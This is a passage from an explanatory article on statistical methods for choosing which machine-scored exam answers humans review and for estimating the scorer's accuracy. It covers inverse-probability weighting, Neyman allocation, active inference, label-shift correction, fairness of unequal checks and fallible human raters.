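Survey statisticians reach the same result by letting each sampled record stand for several others. A record with an inclusion probability of $\pi_i$ counts $1/\pi_i$ times. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form of this estimator in 1952. If $y_i$ is 1 when the machine is right and 0 when it is wrong, the estimate is

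$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{reviewed } i} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}.$$

In the example, a reviewed A counts about 14 times, a B about four times and a C about twice. When the provider fixes the number of reviews for each score in advance, this is the same as weighting by shares. The Horvitz-Thompson form also works when each record has its own chance of review, as in reward sampling.

Weighting each record by the inverse of its inclusion probability requires the true probabilities, which are hard to obtain under the original matrix method. With one-at-a-time draws, for example, raters see about 40 As instead of the 35 that exact proportionality would give. A provider that assumed exact proportionality would count each A 14 times, and its estimate of the machine's accuracy would be about 82% instead of 76%. Weighting by shares avoids this mistake because it uses the number of As that raters actually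 reviewed.

Neither method works for a score that raters never review. The Horvitz-Thompson weight would be one divided by zero, and there would be no $\hat p_m$ to multiply by the score's share. If raters check only the 200 Cs and find 100 of them correct, the machine's accuracy could be anything from 10% to 90%, depending on the other 800 records. The provider could use the old matrix's figures for A and B, but would then be assuming that the machine still performs as it used to, which is one of the things the provider wanted to check.

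### Finding errors or measuring accuracy

Reweighting removes the bias, but the estimate still varies by chance. If $n_m$ is the number of reviewed records with score $m$, its standard error is about

$$\sqrt{\sum_m \left(\frac{N_m}{N}\right)^2 \frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}.$$

This leaves out the finite-population correction, a small reduction that applies because raters see a noticeable share of all the records. The table compares five ways of dividing 200 reviews:

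| Rule | As | Bs | Cs | Errors found | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 35 | 72 | 93 | 71.5 | 0.032 |
| Chances proportional to the error rate | 42 | 75 | 83 | 68 | 0.030 |
| Half uncertainty sampling, half uniform | 68 | 66 | 66 | 60 | 0.028 |
| Neyman allocation | 77 | 71 | 52 | 55 | 0.027 |
| Uniform random auditing | 100 | 60 | 40 | 48 | 0.030 |

Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error for a fixed number of reviews. It assigns each score a number of reviews proportional to the score's share times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the weight introduced earlier for measuring accuracy. Under uncertainty sampling, the As account for 63% of the variance in the estimate but get only 18% of the reviews.

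Measuring accuracy precisely therefore competes with correcting errors. Moving from uncertainty sampling to Neyman allocation lowers the standard error by 0.005, which narrows the 95% confidence interval from ±6.2 to ±5.4 percentage points, but it leaves about 17 more errors uncorrected. For most exam providers, the added precision would not justify the additional errors.

The error-rate rule does better than one might expect. Its standard error is exactly the same as that of a plain average from a uniform sample, whatever the matrix, provided the matrix is right. In the example, it finds 20 more errors than uniform auditing and measures accuracy equally well. (The provider can also weight a uniform sample by shares, which lowers its standard error from 0.030 to 0.028.)

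The conflict is much greater when one common score is almost always right. If the precision of A were 0.99, uncertainty sampling would send only about four As to raters. Its standard error would be 0.030, compared with 0.020 for Neyman allocation, so it would need more than twice as many reviews to measure accuracy equally well.

### The second sample in the exam study

Singla and colleagues drew a second sample of whole candidates, using all six answers from each, rather than reweighting the records drawn for correction. They found that 200 candidates were enough for stable estimates. They used these candidates' answers to calculate 95% confidence intervals for accuracy and QWK, and reported the lower bounds as figures the system was unlikely to fall below.

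A second sample makes sense for an exam that reports only an overall score. To check whether a candidate's score is right, the provider needs human scores for all six answers, and a sample of single answers will rarely include all six from one person. The second sample requires up to 1,200 ratings, fewer if some of those answers have already been reviewed. For an exam version with 7,200 candidates and a 20% budget, that would add at most 14% to the 8,640 ratings used for correction. If 82% of the sampled candidates had the right score, the lower end of the interval would be about 77%.

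The rule for drawing the candidates is harder to justify. Singla and colleagues give each candidate $t$ a weight of

$$\left(1 - \sum_{i \in t} u_i\right)^2,$$

where $u_i$ is the uncertainty of answer $i$. They intend this as a stand-in for the machine's confidence, so that candidates with reliable scores are more likely to be drawn.

Singla and colleagues say they normalise the uncertainties over the entire dataset, so the values add up to 1 across all answers from all candidates. With 1,440 test candidates, the number assumed in the previous section, the average candidate's total would be 1/1,440. Even a candidate with five times that total would have a weight of 0.993, compared with a maximum of 1, so the draw is almost uniform. Their paper describes no reweighting, but a nearly uniform sample hardly needs any.

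Applying the formula to the raw weights, $-\log p$, would give a very different sample. With the printed matrix, a candidate with six answers scored Low B1 has a total of 2.97, and one with six scored High B1 has a total of 0.31. The first would be about eight times as likely to be drawn as the second, which is the opposite of what the rule is meant to do. A candidate with a total of exactly 1 would never be drawn.

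### Square or square root

Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) proved in *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* that the best weight is the square root of the confidence. Singla and colleagues square the weight instead, incorrectly citing this paper as having shown that squared confidence minimises the variance of the estimate.

Kang and colleagues wanted to find rare items in large datasets, such as the video frames that contain a hummingbird in months of footage of flowers. A cheap model gives each frame a probability $a$ of containing one, and people can check only a limited number. The checked frames, suitably reweighted, then show how far the provider of the footage can trust the model's probabilities. For outcomes that are either 0 or 1, the part of the variance that depends on the sampling weights $w$ is proportional to

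$$\sum_i \frac{a_i}{w_i}.$$

For weights that add up to 1, this sum is smallest when $w_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_i}$. Weights proportional to $a_i$ itself are no better than uniform sampling, unless some records have a probability of zero. Kang and colleagues also tried powers of $a_i$ from 0 (uniform) to 1 (proportional) on simulated data, and powers near one half worked best.

In the A, B, C example, let $a$ be the probability that the machine is right, and suppose the provider makes 200 draws with replacement and uses the Horvitz-Thompson type of estimate. The standard error is 0.029 with weights proportional to $\sqrt{a}$, 0.030 with uniform weights or weights proportional to $a$, and 0.036 with weights proportional to $a^2$. Squaring the confidence would therefore be worse here than ignoring it. It did little harm in the exam study only because the normalised uncertainties were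 so small that squaring barely changed the weights.

The square root suits an estimate built from the checked records alone. A provider with an agreement matrix can do better because it also has a prediction for the unchecked records.

### Predictions with a correction

Active statistical inference combines such predictions with an unequal sample. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, start from a model's prediction $f_i$ for every record and use the human labels to correct it. For measuring a scoring machine's accuracy, $f_i$ could be the class precision from the matrix. The estimate is

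$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f_i + \frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\,(y_i - f_i)\right),$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if a rater reviews record $i$ and 0 otherwise. Unreviewed records contribute only their prediction. Reviewed records also contribute the difference between the outcome and the prediction, multiplied by $1/\pi_i$ to represent similar records that nobody reviewed.

Suppose A's precision is 0.9 in the matrix but has since fallen to 0.7. The predictions alone average 0.76. Among the reviewed As, outcomes average 0.2 below the predictions. Since As are half of all records, the correction lowers the estimate by 0.1, to 0.66. The corrected estimate is right on average however bad the predictions are, as long as every record has some chance of review and the provider knows that chance.

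The quality of the predictions affects the variance, which is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\text{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(y-f)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

The first term treats the $N$ records as a sample from a larger population, such as everyone who might take the exam. It remains even if raters review every record, but a provider reporting only on the current records can drop it. The second term comes from reviewing only some of the records. It is large where the prediction is far off and the chance of review is small.

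The second term is smallest under the rule given earlier, with $\pi$ proportional to the square root of the prediction's expected squared error. A record with expected squared error $v$ contributes $v/\pi$ to the variance. A small increase in $\pi$ reduces that contribution at a rate of $v/\pi^2$, which falls as $\pi$ grows. The optimal division of the budget makes this rate the same for all records, so $\pi$ must be proportional to $\sqrt v$. With class precisions as the predictions, the rule becomes Neyman allocation.

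For the matrix method with fixed numbers of reviews, active inference gives the same estimate as weighting by shares. Every A has the same prediction, which cancels out and leaves the average outcome of the reviewed As. Active inference changes the estimate only if predictions differ among records with the same machine score, which requires more information than the matrix contains.

Keeping predictions as probabilities instead of rounding them also helps. If the provider predicted that every C was right, the expected squared error for a C would be 0.5, compared with 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested a similar choice with three language models that labelled social-science texts, and corrected the final regression estimates with a sample of human labels. Using the models' probabilities instead of their most likely label lowered the error of the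 corrected estimates by 3.4% to 20.8% across all nine combinations of model and dataset.

Zrnic and Candès tested active inference on a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US presidential election, to estimate how many people approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's messages to the country. A model trained on half of the respondents predicted each answer from characteristics such as age, education and party, and the sampling rule favoured people whose answers were harder for the model to predict. For the same precision, this required about 25% fewer answers than uniform sampling with the same predictions. Compared with uniform sampling without predictions, it required over 85% fewer for Biden and over 70% fewer for Trump. Most of the saving therefore came from having good predictions, and less from choosing whom to ask.

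### When the uncertainty scores are wrong

The variance formula also shows how active sampling can fail. If the model is confident but wrong about a record, $(y-f)^2$ is large and $\pi$ is small, so the few such records that raters review get very large weights.

Zrnic and Candès demonstrated this by training the Pew model on only ten people. Active sampling then did worse than uniform sampling. When they retrained the model after every 100 new answers, active sampling for Biden needed about 40% fewer answers than it did without retraining, and 30% fewer than uniform sampling. Those two figures imply that active sampling without retraining needed roughly a sixth more answers than uniform sampling.

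They recommend mixing each record's chance of review with a uniform chance, using the same formula that a provider can use to guarantee every score a minimum number of reviews. If the provider has old records with human scores, it can try different mixtures on them and keep the one with the lowest estimated variance.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* develops this into a fuller method. It measures performance by effective sample size, the number of uniformly sampled labels that would give the same precision. On the Pew data, with a model trained on few respondents, active sampling had a smaller effective sample size than uniform sampling, and an optimised mixture of the two had a larger one than either. A small artificial test with 7,000 records and 1,400 labels showed the same pattern when the estimated errors were half their true size in one region and a quarter too large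 elsewhere. The effective sample size was 1,213 for active sampling, 13% below the 1,400 labels used, and 1,491 for the mixture, 6.5% above.

The method seeks the mixture with the lowest variance, but it estimates variance from the same predicted errors that may be wrong. If the original chances of review were proportional to the predicted errors, the calculation would always favor no mixing. The method therefore assumes that the predicted errors could be off by up to a certain amount, and picks the mixture with the lowest variance in the worst case. It sets that amount by cross-validation, testing different values on held-back data. In large samples, a well-chosen mixture is at least as precise as both active and uniform sampling.

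A provider with an agreement matrix faces the same circularity, because it cannot tell from the matrix alone whether the matrix is out of date. Suppose the provider still uses the old matrix to choose records after the update that lowered the machine's precision on A to 0.7. The standard error of its accuracy estimate is then 0.043 under uncertainty sampling, 0.033 under uniform auditing and 0.035 under an equal mixture of the two. When the matrix was right, the mixture had a slightly lower standard error than either method alone. The mixture loses about 12 of 71.5 corrected errors, so it is a reasonable choice for a provider that wants one sample for both correcting errors and estimating accuracy.

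It is less settled how much uniform sampling to mix in. Kang and colleagues used 10% and found that results changed little between 10% and 50%, but that leaving it out risked severe failures. In the OPAL simulation described earlier, three quarters was typically best. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used half.

Wu and colleagues' method chooses one record at a time from all those still unlabelled and updates its model after each label. It was more precise than plain uniform sampling on five of seven datasets. It was less precise on the other two, a set of chemical compounds tested against HIV and a different Pew survey, which asked whether people had lost money to online scams. Compared with uniform sampling that used the same kind of predictions, it was more precise on only four. On the other three, the first update tended to make the model's predictions worse, and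 the method was more precise than that form of uniform sampling once Wu and colleagues stopped updating the model.

Mixing did not solve a problem with an eighth dataset, of credit-card transactions. Only 223 of 142,404 transactions were fraudulent, and the model gave 39 of those a fraud probability below 1%. With labels for 2.5% of the transactions, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true fraud rate only 64.6% of the time, compared with 92.1% for uniform sampling. Wu and colleagues suspect that samples missing the unexpected frauds produced low estimates and overly narrow intervals.

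Exam providers can underestimate their uncertainty when a score is almost always right and raters review only a few records with that score. If the precision of A were 0.99 and raters reviewed four As, they would find no errors 96% of the time. The estimated precision of A would then be exactly 1, and the standard-error formula would include no uncertainty about it. The add-one rule would prevent that, but four records are still weak evidence about the other 496. A minimum number of reviews for each score is a better safeguard.

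### Correcting a total without new reviews

A confusion matrix can also correct a total directly, without anyone choosing or reviewing new records. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For an exam, it estimates how many answers deserve a particular score:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{machine's share} - f}{r - f}.$$

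Here $r$ is recall, how often the machine gives the score to answers that deserve it, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, how often it gives the score to answers that don't. Both come from dividing each entry in the confusion matrix by its column total.

In the 200-answer example from earlier, $r$ for a score of 2 is 0.90. Of the 180 answers that humans scored higher, the machine scored 22 as a 2, so $f$ is 0.122. If the machine scores 30% of the answers in a new exam as a 2, the formula gives an estimated true share of (0.30 − 0.122)/(0.90 − 0.122), or about 23%.

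Using the row probabilities would give 14% instead. That calculation assumes an answer the machine scored 2 is as likely to deserve a 2 as before, while the Rogan-Gladen formula assumes the machine's error rates for answers deserving each score haven't changed. The Rogan-Gladen assumption is usually safer if the new test-takers are weaker or stronger than the old ones.

The same problem arises when one language model judges another's answers. Suppose that, in a sample checked by people, the judge approved 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones. If it approves 66% of a new set, the tested model's accuracy on that set is about (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 60%, so the judge's approval rate overstates it.

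Errors in the matrix carry over into the corrected figure. In the exam example, $r$ is estimated from only 20 answers, and the uncertainty in $r$ and $f$ alone gives the 23% a standard error of about three percentage points. The division can also magnify small errors. If a judge approved 80% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, a one-point error in its approval rate would become a five-point error in the corrected figure. The result can also be negative. If the machine gave a 2 to only 10% of the new answers, fewer than false alarms alone should produce, the formula would put the true share at −3%.

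An education ministry could use such a correction to estimate how many students reached a certain level, because this requires only a total. The correction wouldn't help a test-taker with a wrong score, because it estimates how many scores are wrong without identifying which ones.

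## When the matrix misleads

A matrix that was accurate when the provider built it can give the wrong weights later. One reason is that the row probabilities depend on the mix of test-takers as well as on the machine.

### A different mix of test-takers

Suppose a machine marks answers as pass or fail and gets 90% of each kind right. If half of the old answers deserved a pass, its class precision is 0.9 for both marks. Both weights are then 0.105, so uncertainty sampling is the same as uniform auditing.

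In the next exam, only 100 of 1,000 answers deserve a pass. The machine passes 90 of them, along with 90 of the 900 that should fail, so the precision of a pass is now 0.50. It fails the other 820 answers, 810 of them correctly, so the precision of a fail is 0.988. The weights should be 0.693 for a pass and 0.012 for a fail, a ratio of 56 to 1, but a provider using the old matrix still gives them equal weight. With 100 reviews, the provider finds about 10 of the 100 errors, but would find about 46 with the right weights.

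This is prevalence shift, a change in how common each true score is. The machine's overall accuracy is 90% in both exams, so a provider that monitors only accuracy would not notice the shift.

With more than two scores, the order of the weights can change too. In the 200-answer example from earlier, humans gave 10% of the answers a 2, 50% a 3 and 40% a 4. If a weaker group takes the exam and the shares become 30%, 50% and 20%, the same machine has these precisions:

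| Machine score | Old precision | New precision | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Machine scores of 2 have become much more reliable because more answers deserve a 2. Machine scores of 4 are now wrong a quarter of the time, more often than scores of 3, but under the old weights raters still receive fewer 4s than any other score.

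### Re-estimating the mix

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a way to estimate the new mix without new human scores. In its example, a model flags about 0.1% of chest X-rays as pneumonia in August and 5% in January. The model is the same, so the patients must have changed, and we can use the model's known error pattern to work out by how much.

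Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of all old records with machine score $i$ and human score $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of new records with machine score $i$. The provider looks for a multiplier $v_j$ for each human score, which is how many times as common that score has become. The multipliers have to reproduce the machine scores it now sees:

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\,v_j = \mu_i \quad \text{for every machine score } i.$$

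In the pass/fail example, the machine passes 18% of the new answers, so the two equations are

$$0.45\,v_{\text{pass}} + 0.05\,v_{\text{fail}} = 0.18, \qquad 0.05\,v_{\text{pass}} + 0.45\,v_{\text{fail}} = 0.82.$$

The solution is 0.2 for a pass and 1.8 for a fail, which means passes have fallen from 50% of answers to 10% and fails have risen from 50% to 90%. With only two scores, this method is equivalent to the Rogan-Gladen formula. Lipton and colleagues used the multipliers to retrain classifiers, but the provider can also use them to compute a new agreement matrix, by multiplying each column of $C$ by its $v_j$ and dividing each row by its new total. The precision of a pass becomes 0.45 × 0.2/0.18 = 0.50, which is the correct value.

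The calculation needs three conditions. The machine must treat answers that deserve a given score as it did before, an assumption known as label shift. Every score that the new answers deserve must also occur among the old ones. The columns of the matrix must differ enough for the equations to have a single solution. If the machine can barely distinguish two scores, small chance differences in $\mu$ produce large changes in the multipliers, and some may be negative. Lipton and colleagues set negative multipliers to zero, and suggest merging scores when the equations have no single solution. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares other methods, which either pull the multipliers towards 1 or use the machine's probabilities for each record instead of only its final score.

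No version of the matrix helps if the machine never gives the score in question. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model that checked automated transaction agents' conversations for faults and flagged none in one batch. Correcting the batch's flag rate of zero to account for missed faults can't show how many faults there were, so human checks would be the only way to find out.

The repair works well when the label-shift assumption holds. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a language model that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. Half of the new answers were correct, while the share of correct old answers was varied from 25% to 75%. Estimates based on the column probabilities stayed unbiased throughout, but those based on the row probabilities did not. When 25% of the old answers were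 correct, the row-based estimate of the share of correct new answers was about 32% instead of 50%.

A confusion-matrix correction reduces bias when the share of records in each class has changed, but it is less precise than some alternatives when the share hasn't changed. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) compared it with a method that learns how the judge's numerical scores relate to human labels. When the shares changed, the score-based method was off by up to 0.14, while the confusion-matrix correction had an average bias below 0.007. When they didn't, the typical error was 0.032 for the confusion-matrix correction and 0.009 for the score-based method.

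Lipton and colleagues therefore suggest applying the correction only when a shift has probably occurred. The provider can check this by comparing the old and new shares of each machine score. Under their three conditions, these shares change only if the true mix does. A fall in passes from 50% to 18% would be unmistakable in 1,000 answers.

### When the repair fails

The label-shift assumption is doubtful for exams because scores such as B1 and B2 divide a continuous range of ability, and the machine makes most of its mistakes near the boundaries. If a weaker group takes the exam, a larger share of those who deserve a B1 will be only just above A2, so the machine will give them an A2 more often than before. The column probabilities then change along with the mix.

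Medical researchers call this the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, describe a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. In a study comparing clear hospital cases with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, it correctly classifies 97% of infected people and 97% of uninfected people. In the general population, where more people are near the threshold, the figures are 72% and 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients are infected, the hospital figures imply that a positive result is right 78% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Knowing the exact prevalence doesn't prevent this error. The effect also occurs in some real tests. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses of diagnostic tests, in which about one in three showed a clear link between prevalence and the column figures.

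The machine may also score answers of the same quality differently depending on their source. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), one language model, Mistral Large, judged two others' answers to biology questions. The judge's score was the share of correct answers it recognised plus the share of incorrect answers it recognised, minus 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfect judgement scores 1. It scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the uncorrected judgements put it 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33 points.

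A new exam question or a different kind of microphone could also change a speech scorer's error rates. Researchers often have to accept this risk. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's error rates on 164 pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The test set contained no pairs in which humans had written both comments. The paper assumes that the error rates carry over to such pairs, which it calls plausible but untested.

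Lipton and colleagues describe a partial check. The provider weights each old answer by the multiplier for its human score, then compares features such as length or speaking rate with those of the new answers. If the assumption holds, the features should differ only by chance. A mismatch is a reason to doubt the assumption, but a match on a few features can't prove that the error rates are the same. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that if the records and their true classes can change in any way, old labels and unlabelled new records don't determine how a model now scores each class. New human labels do, which is a good reason to keep reviewing some records with every score.

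### Groups hidden within a score

A class precision is an average over all records with the same machine score. Suppose the machine gives 1,000 answers the same score, with a precision of 0.7. It is right 75% of the time for 800 of them, but only 50% of the time for the other 200, perhaps because they were recorded on poor microphones. The average is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7, so every answer gets a weight of 0.357. Separate matrices would give each of the 800 answers a weight of 0.288 and each of the other 200 a weight of 0.693.

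Reviewing 100 of these answers finds about 30 errors with the single weight and would find about 34 with separate weights. The gain is modest, and separate matrices have fewer old records per row. But the small group's share can change. If half of the next exam's answers come from poor microphones, the precision drops to 0.625, even though the machine scores each group as accurately as before.

The repair for prevalence shift can miss changes within subgroups. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) tested artificial data in which the mix of true classes changed within subgroups. Methods that allowed for this did better than the method of Lipton and colleagues, which assumes one change for the whole population. In an exam, one school's candidates might improve while another's get worse, leaving the overall mix the same.

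### Is it fair to check some people more than others?

Uncertainty sampling bases the chance that a human checks a record on a score from the machine, whose reliability is in question. With 200 reviews in the A, B, C example, that chance is 46% for a C and 7% for an A.

The objection to this is clearest when the machine has scored two candidates' answers wrongly. One candidate is more than six times as likely as the other to have the mistake corrected, only because the machine makes that kind of mistake more often. Uniform auditing would give each of them a 20% chance, and it is also easy to explain to candidates.

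The case for unequal chances is that people care more about getting the right score than about being checked. Here are the expected error rates after the review, including the answers that raters have corrected:

| Machine score | No review | Uniform auditing | Uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 8% | 9% |
| B | 30% | 24% | 23% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 27% |

Uniform auditing gives every candidate the same chance of being checked, but it leaves those with a C five times as likely to have a wrong score as those with an A. Uncertainty sampling reduces that ratio to about three, but raises the error rate for the As by one percentage point. It also finds more errors for the same money, and Singla and colleagues point out that price matters most to poorer candidates and to those who have to take an exam several times.

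A candidate who already has the highest possible score can't gain from a review, whereas candidates with a Low B1 in the printed matrix have little to lose. If high scores are also more reliable, uncertainty sampling mostly helps candidates with low scores and leaves lucky high scores unchecked.

Hidden groups are a more serious problem, because a score's overall precision can conceal a much lower precision for some speakers. Suppose a score has a precision of 0.95, but 5% of the answers with that score come from speakers of a dialect that the machine handles badly, and only half of those answers are scored correctly. Every answer with that score gets a weight of 0.051, while the dialect speakers' error rate would justify 0.693, almost 14 times as much. If other scores have much lower precisions, these speakers would get fewer human checks than under uniform auditing, even though they are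 among the people most likely to need one.

A provider could use a separate matrix for dialect speakers, but that would use a personal characteristic to decide who gets a human check, which may be unlawful or unwelcome even when it helps. The provider could instead improve how the machine handles the dialect. Either way, it has to know about the problem first, and one way to find out is to reserve part of the budget for uniform sampling.

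On balance, unequal chances of a human check seem easier to defend than equal ones when the matrix is accurate, because they make candidates' risks of a wrong score more equal. That defence depends on the error rates for actual groups of people, so a provider should measure those rates before relying on it.

### When human raters are wrong too

So far, every review of a wrong score has corrected it. If raters also make mistakes, replacing a machine score with a human one changes the chance that the score is right from $p$ to $a$, where $a$ is the accuracy of a single human rater on such records. The expected gain per review is

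$$a - p,$$

instead of $1 - p$. "Right" here means the score that a careful panel would agree on.

If $a$ is 0.85, reviewing 100 answers with a precision of 0.9 lowers the expected number of correct scores from 90 to 85. In the A, B, C example, 200 reviews have these effects:

| Rule | Net gain, perfect raters | Net gain, raters right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random auditing | 48 | 18 |
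| Uncertainty sampling | 71.5 | 41.5 |
| Worst score first | 100 | 70 |

Fallible raters reduce the gain under every rule, but they also make the choice of records more important. Uncertainty sampling now gains 2.3 times as much as uniform auditing, up from 1.5 times, because half of the reviews in uniform auditing go to As, where raters introduce more errors than they fix. Reviewing more records can even make the results worse. If raters replace every B and C, 87.5% of all scores are right, but if they also replace the As, only 85% are.

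The matrix can hide this harm. Suppose the scale has only two scores, the machine is right 90% of the time, and the old human scores came from single raters who were right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the machine and human scores agree on 78% of the answers (0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15). The provider would take 0.78 as the machine's precision and expect reviews to help.

Human raters agree much more on some tasks than on others. In the four educational tasks that Xu and colleagues studied, agreement between the two annotators ranged from 0.87 for sorting learning objectives by type to 0.60 for rating the grammar of sentences written by language learners. These figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement.

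Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Correlation*, provide figures that come close to measuring $a - p$ directly. They used three sets of sentence pairs for which five people had each judged whether one sentence follows from the other. All five agreed on only 55% to 60% of the pairs. The researchers compared the majority's answer with that of a language model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The results for one of the sets were:

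| Human agreement | Share of pairs | One person matches the majority | Machine matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 100% | 89% |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 80% | 78% |
| Three or fewer agree | 16% | 60% | 61% |

The machine was wrong on 39% of the most disputed pairs and 11% of the undisputed ones. Sampling to catch machine errors would therefore favour the disputed pairs, but a single person did no better than the machine on those. Almost all of the gain from a human check came from pairs that people find easy. The comparison also overstates human accuracy, because each person's own answer counted towards the majority.

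The matrix method can't identify individual disputed records, but a score with low precision may contain many of them. Before giving such a score a large weight, a provider could have two people independently re-score a sample of its records.

It can also avoid letting one rater overrule the machine. In the two-score example, when a rater disagrees with a machine score with a true precision of 0.9, the machine is right 61% of the time. If a second rater settles each disagreement, as in TOEFL's older procedure, the share of correct scores rises from 90% to about 95% instead of falling to 85%. Raters disagree with the machine on 22% of these records, so this takes 122 ratings for every 100 records. The calculation assumes that all errors are independent. They probably aren't on disputed answers, which would make the real gain smaller.

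### Updating the matrix

Every review adds a record with both a machine score and a human score, so the provider can keep its matrix current without extra human scoring. Uncertainty sampling selects records at random within each row, so the new row probabilities are unbiased.

The column probabilities are not, and the repair for prevalence shift depends on them. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, because doctors usually verify a diagnosis only in patients whose test looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

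| Scan result | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors took biopsies from three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. Scaling each row up to its full number of patients gives about 67 detected cancers out of 117, or 57%. The share of healthy patients with a normal scan rises from 58% to 91%. An exam provider would make the same correction by weighting each new row by its number of records, as it does when estimating overall accuracy.

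The corrected figures are unreliable if raters find only a few errors among the rarely checked scores. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected detection rate would be 77%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers conclude that the standard corrections are inadequate in such cases.

The correction also assumes that only the machine's score determined which records were checked. If exam staff also send raters any answer that sounds odd to them, the reviewed records no longer represent their rows of the matrix. If a second signal influences the choice and is recorded, the provider can make the correction separately for each combination of score and signal. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes this approach for patients who have had several screening tests.

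Reward sampling biases the rows themselves, because an answer's chance of review depends on the candidate's other answers. Suppose 1,000 answers have a machine score of 4. Of these, 900 belong to candidates like Ana in the earlier example, whose other answers also scored 4, and the machine is right on 90% of them. The other 100 belong to borderline candidates like Carla, whose answers are weaker overall, and the machine is right on 60%. The true class precision is 0.87. With the expected rewards from Ana's example, about 96% of the first reviews would go to the borderline candidates, and the provider would record a precision of about 0.61.

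Using that row in the next exam would raise the apparent error rate of a 4 from 13% to 39%. Weighting each reviewed record by the inverse of its inclusion probability would remove the bias, but the few reviewed answers from candidates like Ana would have very large weights. Singla and colleagues draw a second, nearly uniform sample to measure accuracy, and it is a better source for these error rates.

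### A new machine

A confusion matrix describes one version of one scorer, so it no longer applies once the scorer is replaced or retrained, even if the new version is more accurate. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-5 on their four educational tasks, accuracy rose on all of them. They estimated that the improvement came mainly from fewer errors specific to the model, while errors due to ambiguity in the task changed by less than one percentage point. An old matrix would therefore be badly wrong about some errors and roughly right about others, and raters couldn't tell from the matrix which were which. Changing a language model's prompt can have the same effect.

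The provider can replace the matrix without new human scores by running the new machine on the old human-scored records and counting the agreements again. Fiedler notes that this is already common advice for language models used as judges. It works only if the old answers still resemble the new ones and the developers didn't use those old answers to train the new machine. A provider that trains its machine on its raters' corrections, as Cambridge did for Linguaskill, therefore has to set some corrections aside for the next matrix.

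## Confidence estimated for each record

One class precision can cover groups of records with very different error rates, as with the poor microphones in the earlier example. Suppose a machine gives 300 records the same score and is right on 90% of 150 of them but only 50% of the other 150, so the class precision is 0.7. If raters can review half of the records, the matrix method selects a random half, and they find about 45 of the 90 errors. They would find about 75 if they reviewed only the less reliable group.

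To tell the groups apart, the provider needs a confidence score for each record, which estimates the chance that its machine score is right. The earlier formula for the gain over uniform auditing still applies, with each record's own error rate in place of the error rate of its score. Here the error rates average 0.3 and have a standard deviation of 0.2, so drawing records with chances proportional to their error rates would find 1 + (0.2/0.3)², or 1.44, times as many errors as uniform auditing. Matrix weights would find the same number of errors in these records as uniform auditing.

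### Sources of confidence scores

Many scoring models calculate a probability for every possible score and give the record the likeliest one. That highest probability is the simplest confidence score. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, obtained one from a language model by calculating how likely the model was to write each permitted grade. They then rescaled the results:

$$P(g) = \frac{e^{z_g/T}}{\sum_h e^{z_h/T}}$$

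Here $z_g$ is the log-likelihood of grade $g$, and the temperature $T$ is a single number chosen using answers people had already graded. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together and one below 1 moves them further apart, but the likeliest grade stays the same. The best temperature was 0.34 for exams from a data-mining course and 1.82 for a set of engineering answers, so the raw probability of the likeliest grade was too low for the exams and too high for the engineering answers. Rescaling makes the probabilities easier to interpret but does little to improve the choice of records. With only two possible grades, it leaves the records in the same order.

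A provider can also train a second model to predict whether the machine's score will match a human's. It marks each old record 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch and fits these outcomes to features of the record. Texas does this for its state tests using probit regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability:

$$P(\text{match}) = \Phi(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots)$$

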